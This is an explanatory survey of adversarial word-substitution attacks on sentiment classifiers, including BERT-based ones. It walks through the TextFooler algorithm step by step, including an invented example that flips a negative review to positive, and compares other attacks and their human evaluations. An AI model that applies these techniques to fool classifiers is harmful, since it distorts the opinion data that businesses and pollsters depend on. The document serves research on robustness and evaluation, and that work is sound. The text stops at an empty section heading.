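# Adversarial text attacks on sentiment classifiers: human prediction consistency, semantic similarity and language fluency

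## What are the three criteria for an adversarial text?

An adversarial text attack makes small changes to a text so that a machine-learning model makes an error but people still read the text as before. Much of the research on these attacks targets sentiment classifiers, which label a text as positive or negative (sometimes neutral). Businesses and pollsters run these models on reviews and social media posts to learn what people think of a product or a politician. Someone who alters a hostile review so that the classifier labels it positive can distort the results.

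*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced the TextFooler attack, sets three criteria for an adversarial text, which later attacks have adopted. They are human prediction consistency (people give the changed text the same label as the original), semantic similarity (the changed text means the same as the original) and language fluency (the changed text looks natural and grammatical). An attack needs such criteria because an attacker who could change anything could simply rewrite a complaint as a compliment, and the classifier's new label would be correct.

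### The classifier and its test sets

A classifier takes in a text and returns a label, usually with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Given "Great character interaction", a sentiment classifier might return "positive, 0.97". Many of the classifiers in this literature start from BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, which developers then train further on labeled reviews.

Researchers mostly test attacks on the same few English datasets. MR contains 5,331 positive and 5,331 negative sentences from film reviews on Rotten Tomatoes, with an average length of 20 words. IMDB contains whole film reviews, 215 words long on average, and Yelp contains reviews of restaurants and other businesses, 152 words long on average. Yelp reviews with one or two stars count as negative and those with four or five as positive, and the dataset excludes three-star reviews. The difference in length affects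 attacks a good deal, since one replaced word is 5% of an average MR sentence but less than half a percent of an average IMDB review.

### Adversarial examples, access and success

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed so that a classifier that was right about the original gets it wrong. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a BERT classifier labels the sentence "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative. Changing "film" to "films" makes the label positive, though a reader would still understand that the reviewer disliked the film. A word substitution attack like this one replaces chosen words, usually with supposed synonyms, and leaves the rest unchanged. The words that an attack considers as replacements for one word form its candidate set.

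An attacker with white-box access knows the classifier's architecture and parameters, and can calculate directly which words most affect its output. An attacker with black-box access can only submit texts and see the output. TextFooler is a black-box attack that relies on confidence scores: if replacing a word lowers the score for "negative" from 0.95 to 0.70, the attacker knows that the replacement helped, even though the label has not changed. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *LBA* that most commercial services return no scores. An attacker who sees only labels learns nothing from a replacement until the label changes, and each attempt costs money and adds to the risk of detection.

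Two measures of an attack's success are common. The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts for which the attack finds a change that fools the classifier. After-attack accuracy is the classifier's accuracy once all successful changes are in place. If the attack targets every text the classifier got right, either measure can be calculated from the other and the original accuracy. For example, TextFooler reduced one older neural network's accuracy on IMDB from 89.8% to 0.3%, so it succeeded on 89.5 of every 89.8 texts it attacked, or 99.7%. Neither measure shows whether the altered reviews still made sense.

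### Why images need fewer rules than text

The idea of an adversarial example came from image recognition. *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) repeats the standard illustration, in which a researcher adds noise too faint for a person to see to a photograph of a panda, and the classifier labels it a gibbon with high confidence. For images, visual similarity is nearly the only condition needed, because a picture that looks the same to a person still shows the same thing.

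Morris and colleagues observe that two different strings of words are never indistinguishable, so a reader with both versions can point to every change. One wrong word can make a sentence incoherent, and adding "not" or replacing "amazing" with "awful" can reverse its sentiment. If the classifier then changes its answer, the new answer is right, so an attack that could use such changes would always succeed without exposing any weakness in the classifier. Xu and colleagues give a subtler example, in which "good" becomes "tolerable". The two sentences look alike and the words are not opposites, yet a reader may well label them differently. Because similarity to the original does not guarantee that the label stays the same, adversarial text needs a separate criterion for the label.

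### The criteria and the formula

Jin and colleagues set three criteria for an adversarial text. People should classify it the same way as the original, it should keep the original's meaning "as judged by humans", and it should look natural and be grammatically correct. They introduced these criteria partly to criticize earlier attacks, several of which misspelled words and so produced ungrammatical sentences.

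The formal condition in the same paper is much thinner. Let F be the classifier, X the original text and X_adv the altered one. The altered text must satisfy

F(X_adv) ≠ F(X), and Sim(X_adv, X) ≥ ε

The first part requires the classifier to give the altered text a different label. In the second part, Sim scores how alike two texts are, and ε is the minimum score, which the attacker sets in advance. A test like this, which an altered text must pass during the search, is called a constraint.

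To compute Sim, one needs texts in the form of numbers. A word embedding is a list of numbers standing for a word, placed so that words used alike lie close together. A sentence encoder does the same for a whole sentence; TextFooler uses one called the Universal Sentence Encoder. Cosine similarity then measures how closely two such lists point the same way. For lists u and v it is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

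where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and |u| is the length of u. The lists (1, 2) and (2, 4) point in exactly the same direction and score 1, while (1, 2) and (2, 1) score 4/5, or 0.8. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but the calculation is the same.

The formula thus includes a similarity score but no human judgments, so it doesn't measure human prediction consistency. It measures semantic similarity only through a machine's estimate, and fluency only to the extent that clumsy wording lowers that estimate. Jin and colleagues did ask human judges about all three criteria, but only after the attack had finished, and for sentiment they used a sample of 100 altered MR sentences.

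Similarity scores are an imperfect substitute for human judgment because they detect opposites poorly. "Good" and "bad" appear in similar sentences, so ordinary word embeddings place them near each other. TextFooler uses counter-fitted embeddings, which are adjusted to push synonyms together and antonyms apart. Other attacks, including BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE, find replacements with a masked language model, such as BERT, which is trained to predict a hidden word from its context. If the last word of "the food was great" is hidden, "awful" fits as well as "excellent". *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) gives this as one possible reason why human judges found the meaning changed in so many of that attack's outputs. A similarity check afterwards may not catch the swap either. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) warns that replacing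 an adjective with its antonym could go undetected by BERTScore, an automatic measure that compares two texts word by word using BERT's embeddings.

Seven years after TextFooler, the formal goal of an attack has expanded. Guo and colleagues look for the altered text with the highest combined similarity and fluency that changes the classifier's label within a limited number of queries. They measure similarity with a sentence encoder and the share of words changed. They measure fluency by counting new grammar errors and by perplexity, which is high when a language model gives the wording a low probability. The combined score still does not include the label a person would choose.

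### A worked example

In *Breaking BERT*, Subedi, Shah and colleagues (2025) adopt the three criteria for an attack on tweets and illustrate them with four altered versions of the post "I have been dying for those!! They're just so expensive in little sizes."

| Change | Verdict of Subedi and colleagues |
|---|---|
| "dying" becomes "laughing" | breaks semantic similarity |
| "expensive" becomes "cheap" | breaks human prediction consistency |
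| a spelling error | breaks language fluency |
| "dying" becomes "craving", "little" becomes "petite" | meets all three |

The example is useful, but its failures overlap more than they appear to in the table. "I have been laughing for those" is bad English as well as a change of meaning. Replacing "expensive" with "cheap" reverses the meaning, so that version breaks at least two criteria. Even the successful version is slightly odd, since many English speakers would write "craving those" without "for".

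A harder problem is that the original post's sentiment is unclear. The writer badly wants something and complains about the price. Subedi and colleagues call the post positive when they explain why the fourth version succeeds. But if it is positive, it is hard to see why "cheap" should reverse the sentiment, because a keen buyer who finds low prices is, if anything, happier. The second verdict makes sense if the original is a complaint. Subedi and colleagues also attack only tweets that the classifier labels negative, so they would never have targeted a post that both the classifier and its readers took as positive.

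Their formal condition does not settle such cases either. It follows TextFooler's, with the similarity threshold at 0.9, except that an attack also succeeds if the label stays negative but the confidence score drops below 0.5. One of the outputs they print changes "stupid" to "rediculous" [sic] in a tweet about "stupid bipolar weather", although their own example of a text that fails on fluency was a misspelling.

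### When readers disagree about the original

Human prediction consistency depends on people agreeing about the sentiment of the original text, and with tweets they often don't. In *Sentiment Analysis* (Kenyon-Dean, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018), five people labeled each of 7,026 tweets as positive, negative, objective (no sentiment) or complicated. All five agreed on 34.4% of the tweets. The most common label got exactly three votes on 28.0% and fewer than three on 7.9%. People disagreed more about tweets that expressed sentiment. Objective tweets made up 78% of the unanimous group but only half of the group with three votes. If a tweet's original label won three to two and the altered version loses that majority, the attack may have changed how people read the tweet, or the change may come from using different annotators.

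More recent figures suggest that much of this disagreement is about how strong a text's sentiment is, or whether it has any. In *NEPSEE* (2026), a collection of sentences from Nepali tweets, two annotators chose the same point on a five-point scale for 49.5% of 4,943 sentences and took opposite sides on 2.4%. Most of their disagreements were over whether a sentence was neutral. MR, IMDB and Yelp have no neutral label, so annotators can't disagree about that, but a reader who finds a review lukewarm must still choose positive or negative.

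Some disagreement remains even there. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people about reviews from these three sources. Participants gave unaltered reviews the dataset's own label 88.78% of the time. Without that baseline, a test of the first criterion would count disagreement over reviews that were already ambiguous as an effect of the attack.

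### Other lists of criteria

Xu and colleagues use four criteria because they also count fooling the classifier. The other three are similarity to the original, fluency and preservation of the label. They propose automatic scores for every criterion except preservation of the label, which they consider "inherently a human decision".

Morris and colleagues treat fooling the classifier as the attack's goal and set out four kinds of constraint, which they illustrate with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks the constraint on semantics, and changing "compare" to "compares" breaks the one on grammaticality. Writing "5umm3r's" breaks the one on overlap, which limits how many characters may differ. "Am I gonna compare thee" breaks non-suspicion, the requirement that the text should not look modified. The line would pass as casual speech,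 but not as Shakespeare's writing. Language fluency, as Jin and colleagues define it, covers both correct grammar and a natural look, but a sentence with no errors can still give a reader the impression that a machine has altered it.

Morris and colleagues set no separate constraint for preserving the label, because they reason that text with the same meaning normally has the same correct label. They acknowledge exceptions. For a classifier that distinguishes modern from early modern English, for example, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. The reasoning holds for sentiment if people, rather than a similarity score, judge the meaning. But texts with the same label can differ in meaning, as "great food" and "great service" do, so readers who agree on the sentiment of an altered review have not confirmed that its meaning is unchanged.

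Dyrmishi and colleagues reduce the list to two properties, validity and naturalness. A text is valid if people give it its original label after it has been altered. It is natural if people think a human wrote it, which the study breaks down into suspicion, grammar, meaning, and whether readers can pick out the altered words. Meaning covers both whether the text is clear and whether it matches the original, so semantic similarity, which Jin and colleagues treat as a separate criterion, is part of naturalness here.

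| List | Same label for people | Same meaning | Natural and grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | human prediction consistency | semantic similarity | language fluency |
| Xu and colleagues | label preservation | similarity | fluency |
| Morris and colleagues | expected to follow from semantics | semantics | grammaticality, non-suspicion |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | validity | part of naturalness | naturalness |

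The word "valid" has different meanings in these studies. In its fullest sense, a valid adversarial example fools the classifier and meets the three criteria. Jin and colleagues apply the word to any altered text that satisfies their formula, even if no person has read it. For Dyrmishi and colleagues, a text can be valid even if it is ungrammatical or shares only its sentiment with the original.

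## How does an attack try to meet the criteria?

A word substitution attack may try hundreds of versions of a text before one fools the classifier. That is too many for people to judge, so the attack relies on automatic constraints instead. TextFooler, the usual point of comparison for later attacks, ranks the words of a text by how much the classifier depends on them, then replaces them in that order until the classifier's label changes. Most later attacks share this basic plan.

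### Ranking the words

As a black-box attack, TextFooler has to find the important words by experiment. It deletes one word at a time, submits what remains, and records how far the confidence score for the original label drops. Let X be the text, Y its correct label, F_Y(X) the confidence score for Y, and X∖w the text without the word w. If the classifier still returns Y after the deletion, the importance of w is

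I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

If the deletion changes the label to some other label Z, TextFooler adds the rise in confidence for Z:

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)]

For a classifier with only two labels, whose scores sum to 1, the longer formula doesn't change the ranking. Any score that "negative" loses goes to "positive", so the formula doubles the importance of a word whose removal flips the label. Such a word already ranked above every word whose removal leaves the label unchanged. The extra term can change the ranking only when a classifier has three or more labels.

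TextFooler then removes stop words, very common words such as "the" and "when", from the ranking. Jin and colleagues do this to protect the grammar. It also happens to protect the sentiment, because the stop-word list in their code includes "not", "no" and "never", so the attack cannot replace these negations.

### Choosing a replacement

Starting with the most important word, TextFooler goes through these steps:

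1. It collects up to 50 of the word's nearest neighbors in the counter-fitted embeddings, provided that their cosine similarity to the word is above 0.7. This is the candidate set.
2. It removes candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and compares versions with the Universal Sentence Encoder. Candidates that score below a minimum, ε, drop out.
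4. It submits the surviving versions to the classifier. If any of them changes the label, the attack ends and returns the one most similar to the original text.
5. If none does, it keeps the candidate that lowers the confidence in the original label most, and moves on to the next word with that change in place.

If the attack runs out of words before the label changes, it has failed on that text.

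### TextFooler on an invented review

The review and all the scores in this example are invented. Suppose a classifier labels "The script is dull and the ending feels lazy" as negative, with a score of 0.94. TextFooler deletes each word in turn, and after the stop words drop out the ranking is:

| Deleted word | Score for "negative" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| lazy | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| dull | 0.70 | 0.24 |
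| ending | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| script | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| feels | 0.93 | 0.01 |

The attack starts with "lazy". Suppose that the sentence test requires a score of at least 0.88 and that the embeddings offer five neighbors:

| Candidate | Word similarity | Sentence score | Score for "negative" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slothful | 0.81 | 0.84 | | fails the sentence test |
| idle | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.62 | chosen |
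| sluggish | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.71 | passes, but lowers the score less |
| laziness | 0.72 | | | wrong part of speech |
| complacent | 0.58 | | | too far from "lazy" |

Neither "idle" nor "sluggish" brings the score below 0.5, so TextFooler keeps "idle" and tries replacing "dull". "Drab" lowers the score to 0.46 and "monotonous" to 0.43. Either would change the label, so the attack takes whichever leaves the text closer to the original. If that is "drab", the result is "The script is drab and the ending feels idle", which the classifier labels positive.

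Most readers would still call this a bad review, so the label is unchanged. The sentence passed every filter, even though nobody says that an ending "feels idle" and the complaint that the writers made no effort is gone.

### How the released code differs

Morris and colleagues report that TextFooler uses a word-similarity threshold of 0.5, although its paper gives 0.7. A comment in TextAttack, an open-source library that reimplements published attacks, also gives 0.5 and cites the released code. The two reports are not independent, because Morris is an author of both, but TextFooler's first author, Di Jin, is also an author of TextAttack. At the lower threshold, "complacent" would have remained a candidate replacement for "lazy".

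The library's version also allows nouns and verbs to replace each other, and its sentence test is narrower than the paper suggests. The test compares 15-word stretches and skips shorter texts. The invented review has nine words, so "slothful" would have reached the classifier without this test.

The test also compares each new version with the previous one, not with the original. TextFooler's printed algorithm does the same, although the paper's prose describes a comparison with the original. After a dozen replacements in a long review, the final version can be far from the original even if each version was close to the one before it.

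A coding mistake made the test stricter. The encoder's score depends on the angle between the lists of numbers that represent the two texts, and according to TextAttack, the original code doesn't divide this angle by π. With the division, a minimum score of 0.5 would accept any two texts up to 90 degrees apart. Without it, the limit is about 29 degrees, which corresponds to the cosine similarity of 0.88 in the example.

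### Which filter stands for which criterion

Two of the filters are proxies for semantic similarity. The embedding threshold compares only the original word with its replacement, and the sentence encoder compares the full texts. Ranking the words also helps preserve meaning, because an attack that starts with the most influential words needs fewer changes.

TextFooler relies on a part-of-speech filter and the protection of stop words to keep the text fluent, but these are loose tests of grammar. In one example from Jin and colleagues, "faces are very expressive" becomes "face are very affective". The swap of "faces" for "face" passes the filter because both are nouns, even though the verb no longer agrees. TextFooler doesn't directly test whether a word is natural in its context, though an odd word may affect the sentence encoder's score.

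The attack has no filter that checks human prediction consistency, so it relies on the semantic similarity filters to meet that criterion. If "understated" had been a neighbor of "dull" and had passed the tests, the attack could have substituted it, even though calling a script understated is closer to praise.

### Results against BERT

Jin and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 texts from each dataset. Against a BERT classifier, the results on the three sentiment datasets were:

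| | MR | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | 86.0% | 90.9% | 97.0% |
| After-attack accuracy | 11.5% | 13.6% | 6.6% |
| Share of words changed | 16.7% | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| Sentence-encoder similarity | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Queries per text | 166 | 1,134 | 827 |

These figures correspond to attack success rates of about 87%, 85% and 93%. At the datasets' average lengths, the attack changed about three words in an MR sentence, 13 in an IMDB review and 21 in a Yelp review. BERT was more robust than the two older neural networks in the same test. The accuracy of one of those networks fell to 0.0% on IMDB after the attack changed 3.5% of the words.

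The average similarity on MR is 0.65, well below the 0.88 that the code requires at each step. Comparing texts step by step can produce such a gap, and so can the exemption for short texts, since many MR sentences have fewer than 15 words.

Jin and colleagues also found that, in their text classification results, the similarity score falls almost linearly as the share of changed words rises (r² = 0.94). They take this as a sign that both are good measures of how much a text has changed. It could equally mean that the encoder adds little to a simple count of replaced words, which cannot distinguish a good synonym from a bad one.

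When Jin and colleagues randomly chose which words to replace, keeping the share of words changed and the replacement step the same, the classifier's accuracy on MR fell only to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. Most of the attack's strength therefore comes from finding the few words the classifier relies on.

Removing the sentence-encoder filter had a much smaller effect. After-attack accuracy fell from 11.5% to 6.2% on MR and from 13.6% to 11.2% on IMDB, and average similarity on MR fell from 0.65 to 0.58. The filter does block some absurd substitutions. Without it, the attack changed "melrose place" to "melrose mise", and with it, to "melrose spot". But the filter is not demanding, since removing it lowered accuracy so little. When Morris and colleagues later tightened the thresholds to match human judgments, most of the attacks no longer succeeded.

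### TextFooler's own test with human judges

Jin and colleagues ran a test on 100 altered MR sentences, with two judges completing each task. The judges were native English speakers with a university-level education who had passed a trial batch.

For fluency, the judges rated a shuffled mix of original and altered sentences for grammar on a scale from 1 to 5. The originals averaged 4.22 and the altered sentences 4.01. For human prediction consistency, they labeled the sentences positive or negative, and the labels of the original and altered versions agreed 92% of the time. For semantic similarity, they compared each altered sentence with its original and called it similar (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The average score was 0.91.

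Some outputs meet the criteria. One review complained of characters "cast in impossibly contrived situations" who are "totally estranged from reality". TextFooler changed the phrases to "impossibly engineered circumstances" and "fully estranged". A reader would lose very little of the meaning, but the classifier switched from negative to positive.

But the sample was only 100 sentences, so sampling error alone leaves the true rate of agreement between about 85% and 96%. The judges did not label the same unaltered sentence twice, so some of the 8% disagreement may be ordinary inconsistency rather than an effect of the attack. The sentences also came from an attack on an older network, the WordLSTM, which required changing slightly fewer words than the attack on BERT did (14.9% against 16.7%). In later studies with different questions and more readers, TextFooler scored considerably lower.

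### Other sources of replacement words

Counter-fitted embeddings give each word the same vector in every sentence, so an attack that relies on them alone can choose a replacement that doesn't fit the context. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example "The restaurant service was poor", where such an attack might replace "poor" with "broke". Other attacks account for context by testing whether a replacement fits the sentence or by drawing candidates from another source.

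*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) used counter-fitted embeddings before TextFooler did, and added a language model to test fluency. The attack takes a given word's eight nearest neighbors, drops any that are too distant, and keeps the four with the highest language model probability in that position. It then picks the one that most raises the score for the wrong label.

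It also searches differently, using a genetic algorithm that runs for up to 20 rounds. It creates 60 versions of the text, each with one word changed, and scores them by the classifier's confidence in the wrong label. To make each new version, it picks two existing ones at random, favoring those with higher scores, takes each word at random from one or the other, and changes one more word. On IMDB reviews of at most 100 words, the attack fooled an older neural network 97% of the time and changed 14.7% of the words on average. A simpler attack that made the same kind of changes one after another, without combining texts, succeeded only 52% of the time.

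Dictionaries are another source. The PWWS attack, which Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, takes synonyms from WordNet, a large database of English words. To decide the order of replacement, it gives each word a score

H(w) = φ(S(w)) × ΔP(w)

Here S(w) is the drop in the classifier's confidence when an unknown token replaces the word, φ converts these drops into weights that sum to 1, and ΔP(w) is the largest drop that any synonym of the word causes. PWWS replaces a word early if the classifier depends on it and one of its synonyms lowers the confidence a lot. PWWS lowered one network's accuracy on IMDB from 86.55% to 5.50% by changing only 3.81% of the words. Random synonym replacement changed 22.01% of the words and lowered accuracy only to 45.36%.

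PWWS has no similarity threshold, so it relies on its dictionary alone to preserve meaning. In one example, it changes "this movie was funny as hell" to "laughable as hell". The two words can be synonyms, but "laughable" is usually an insult, and the label stays clear only because the rest of the review praises the movie.

PWWS's rule for names and numbers carries a larger risk. It replaces a named entity with the most frequent entity of the same type from texts with other labels. In a hostile review that rates a film 1/10, it changes only the rating, putting a 7 into it. A reader would probably still label the review negative because it calls the film a "huge no-no", but the attack has changed the reviewer's verdict.

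Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, used HowNet, which describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 basic units of meaning called sememes. In their attack, SememePSO, one word can replace another if they share a part of speech and a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences averaging 17 words, this rule gave about 11 possible replacements per word, compared with about three each for WordNet and the embedding method of Alzantot and colleagues.

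HowNet supplies more substitutes than WordNet partly because it uses a looser idea of synonymy. For "pie" in "She breaks the pie dish", WordNet had no substitutes, while HowNet had "cheese", "popcorn", "ham" and dozens of others. Swapping one food for another rarely changes a review's sentiment, but it does change its meaning. SememePSO searches with particle swarm optimization, in which many versions of the text move step by step toward the best versions found so far. It fooled BERT on 98.7% of IMDB reviews and 91.2% of SST-2 sentences.

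BERT-Attack and BAE both use a masked language model, but they give it different inputs. BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) keeps the original word visible while BERT predicts replacements. Li and colleagues point out that if "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" fits just as well. On IMDB the attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4%, changing 4.4% of the words and using 454 queries per review. TextFooler changed more words, used more than twice as many queries, and left the accuracy slightly higher.

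BAE does hide the word, so it depends more on its filters. BERT can propose antonyms, so both attacks remove them for sentiment classification. This is the closest any of these methods comes to protecting the label itself, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that antonyms and irrelevant words still get through.

BAE can also insert words, which exposes a weakness in the similarity score. Insertion keeps all the original words, so the sentence encoder gives the result a high score, 0.958 on MR compared with 0.871 when BAE only replaces words. In one example, insertions changed "This film offers many delights and surprises" to "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises". The classifier labeled the new sentence negative, even though the insertions added praise. A reader would still recognize the sentiment as positive but might not understand "film platform".

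### A gradient-based attack on tweets

Subedi and colleagues adapt TextFooler for an attacker with white-box access. Their attack ranks the words in a tweet using gradients, which measure how much the classifier's error would change if a word's embedding shifted slightly. Ranking every word takes one forward and one backward pass through the model, whereas TextFooler deletes words one by one and needs a separate query for each.

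Before the attack, the program corrects spelling, expands contractions and deals with slang. It then takes synonyms for the important words from Datamuse, an online word-finding service, and keeps those with the same part of speech. The attack accepts the first candidate that passes the sentence-encoder test and makes the label non-negative, without checking whether another would be closer to the original.

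The attack targeted a BERT model trained on 27,481 tweets labeled positive, neutral or negative. It succeeded on 5,046 tweets, or 64.86% of those the model had labeled negative, changing about two words in each. The model's accuracy fell from 80.33% to 70.29%. Subedi and colleagues attribute the modest fall to their aim of changing one particular label while staying inconspicuous.

The two results are hard to reconcile without knowing more about the successful attacks. If the accuracy figures cover the whole dataset, a fall of 10.04 points is about 2,760 tweets, just over half of the 5,046 successes. Some of the other successes may not have changed the label, since a drop in confidence below 0.5 also counts. Others may have changed a label that was already wrong, because the method attacks every tweet the model classifies as negative, correctly or not. Changing a wrong label doesn't lower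 accuracy and may even correct the mistake.

Subedi and colleagues report no ratings from human readers, so their only evidence for the three criteria is the filters and some sample outputs. One sample changes "that is pretty bad quality" to "that is awesomely iffy quality". The tweet is still a complaint, because it goes on to call the picture probably the worst so far. But few people would write "awesomely iffy", and the minimum sentence-encoder similarity of 0.9 did not exclude it.

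### The attacks side by side

| Attack | How it chooses words to change | Where replacements come from | Main constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | at random, favoring words with many neighbors | counter-fitted embeddings | word distance, language-model score, at most 20% of words changed |
| PWWS | saliency times the drop in confidence | WordNet, plus names and numbers from texts with other labels | no similarity threshold |
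| TextFooler | drop in confidence after deletion | counter-fitted embeddings | word similarity, part of speech, sentence-encoder score |
| SememePSO | swarm search over many versions | HowNet | same sememes, same part of speech, at most 25% of words changed |
| BERT-Attack | drop in confidence after masking | BERT, with the original word visible | no antonyms, cap on words changed, sentence-encoder score |
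| BAE | drop in confidence after deletion | BERT, with the original word hidden | no antonyms, part of speech for replacements, sentence-encoder score of 0.8 |
| Subedi and colleagues | gradients | Datamuse | part of speech, sentence-encoder score of 0.9 |

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) presents GAversary, another word-level attack that uses a genetic algorithm.

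The success rates of these attacks do not show which method is best, because their constraints differ. TextAttack's documentation advises against comparing the published versions directly, since a higher rate may only reflect looser constraints. Even the same attack can give very different results in different experiments. TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on MR to 11.5% in Jin and colleagues' experiments, but only to 30.74% in Garg and Ramakrishnan's. The second paper doesn't explain the gap, though stricter filters would leave accuracy higher.

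TextFooler had a higher reported success rate on IMDB than the genetic attack, but its threshold for word similarity was 0.5 and the genetic attack's was 0.75. When Morris and colleagues gave both attacks the same constraints, the genetic search found more adversarial examples, so TextFooler's advantage had come from accepting worse synonyms.

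## Do readers still see the same sentiment?

No filter in these attacks checks which sentiment a reader would see, so researchers have to test human prediction consistency by asking people. Most studies take similar steps:

1. They collect altered texts that fooled the classifier and mix them with unaltered ones.
2. They show judges one text at a time, without its original, and ask whether it is positive or negative. Some also offer an answer such as "cannot tell".
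3. If several judges label the same text, they combine the answers, often by majority vote.
4. They calculate how often the judges' label for an altered text matches the original's label, and compare that with the rate for unaltered texts.

Judges must not see the original, because they would then know what the writer meant. Someone who has just read "the food was good" is more likely to take "the food was tolerable" as praise. For this reason, Dyrmishi and colleagues made sure nobody labeled two versions of the same review.

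Most studies use the dataset's label for the original text. Jin and colleagues instead had judges label both the original and the altered text, and the two labels agreed 92% of the time for TextFooler.

Xu and colleagues have good reason to leave the label to human judges. A program that decides whether a review is positive is itself a sentiment classifier, and an attack may fool it too. If that program and the target classifier label an altered review differently, someone still has to read the review to find out which is wrong.

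### Six attacks at equal strength

A cautious attack tends to produce better texts than an aggressive one because it changes less. To compare attacks fairly, Xu and colleagues tuned six of them to lower a classifier's accuracy to roughly the same level, then judged the altered texts. They used levels of about 90%, 80% and 70% for Yelp reviews, and about 60%, 50% and 30% for film-review sentences, where the classifier started at 78.8%.

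TextFooler was the only black-box attack of the six, and the other five used the classifier's gradients. Three of those five (FGM, FGVM and DeepFool) shift a word's embedding in a direction that makes the classifier more likely to err, then take the nearest real word, which often produced incoherent text. On Yelp reviews of up to 50 words, FGM's texts scored 17 out of 100 for sentence-encoder similarity at the mildest attack level, when accuracy was 93%. HotFlip, which swaps whole words, fell from 67 at the mildest level to 38 at the strongest. TextFooler scored highest, with 89 at an accuracy of 87% and 84 at 74%. Fluency scores also tended to fall as the attacks grew stronger.

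Xu and colleagues then asked crowd workers to judge texts altered by the three best attacks (TextFooler, HotFlip and TYC, another word-swapping method). For each attack they sampled 50 altered texts at the mildest level and 50 at the strongest. The classifier's label had changed from positive to negative for half of the texts and from negative to positive for the other half. Workers judged whether the altered text was a good paraphrase of the original, how natural it read, and whether its sentiment was positive, negative or impossible to tell. They saw the original only when judging the paraphrase. As a baseline, workers also judged the naturalness and sentiment of 50 unaltered texts.

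All three attacks sacrificed some of the original sentiment to fool the classifier. Xu and colleagues write that the methods partly "cheat" by flipping the sentence's sentiment, and that this was most evident on the short Yelp reviews. These flips affect defense as well as scoring. Developers often try to harden a classifier by training it on altered texts under their original labels, but if the sentiment has flipped, the classifier learns from wrong labels.

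One result does not fit this account: for HotFlip and TextFooler, workers agreed with the original label more often at the strongest level than at the mildest. Xu and colleagues call this interesting but do not explain it. It may be chance, since a rate of about 70% on 50 texts has a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way. The levels may also succeed on different kinds of reviews. An attack that can change only a word or two will succeed mainly on reviews near the classifier's borderline, and readers may find many of those ambiguous too. A stronger attack also succeeds on clear-cut reviews, whose sentiment can still be clear after a few odd word changes. In that case, some of the disagreement at the mildest level existed before the attack, and a baseline of 50 randomly chosen reviews would not reveal it.

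Xu and colleagues also gave the altered texts to a BERT classifier that the attacks had not targeted. TYC's texts fooled it most often and TextFooler's least often. They attribute TextFooler's poor result to its small changes, which push a text just across one classifier's decision boundary. TYC also did worse at preserving content, so some of its apparent success may be cases where the sentiment had changed and BERT classified the new text correctly.

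### How to read an agreement rate

The largest test of label agreement is a survey of 378 people by Dyrmishi and colleagues, which used nine attacks and reviews of at most 50 words. Participants disagreed with the dataset's label on 28.14% of altered reviews and 11.22% of unaltered ones. The paper's headline result is the first figure, but the attacks account for only the difference, about 17 percentage points.

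A drop of 17 points doesn't mean that the attacks reversed the sentiment of 17% of the texts. Let b be the agreement rate for unaltered texts, a the rate for altered texts, and r the share of altered texts whose sentiment really reversed. If judges slip equally often on both kinds of text, then

a = (1 − r)b + r(1 − b), so r = (b − a) / (2b − 1)

With b = 0.8878 and a = 0.7186, r is about 0.22. But suppose the attacks never reverse a review's sentiment and instead garble a share g of the reviews so badly that judges have to guess. Guesses are right half the time, so

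a = (1 − g)b + g/2, and g = (b − a) / (b − ½)

which gives about 0.44. The same agreement rate could therefore mean that 22% of the texts had reversed, that 44% had become unreadable, or some mixture. Participants in this survey had to choose positive or negative, so their labels cannot separate the two. A "cannot tell" answer, which Xu and colleagues offered, helps to do so.

The average also hides large differences between attacks:

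| Attack | Altered reviews labeled correctly |
|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% |
| CLARE | 55.4% |
| SememePSO | 63.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% |
| PWWS | 74.8% |
| FGA (a faster genetic attack) | 84.2% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% |
| IGA (another genetic attack) | 87.5% |
| Unaltered reviews | 88.78% |

Of the nine attacks, only the first five did significantly worse than the unaltered baseline. Participants did little better than chance on BAE and CLARE, which, like BERT-Attack, take their replacements from a masked language model. TextFooler and the faster genetic attack use counter-fitted embeddings, which seem to preserve the label quite well.

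Each participant labeled five altered reviews, for a total of about 1,900 labels, or 210 per attack. The margin of error for each attack is at most about seven percentage points, so the order of the top four means little, but the gap between BAE and TextFooler is far too wide to be due to chance. Earlier human checks were much smaller. By the same researchers' count, two people took part in the check for TextFooler, three each in those for BAE, BERT-Attack and SememePSO, six in the one for PWWS and 20 in the one for the original genetic attack. The papers that introduced FGA and IGA included no human check.

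### When people write the attacks

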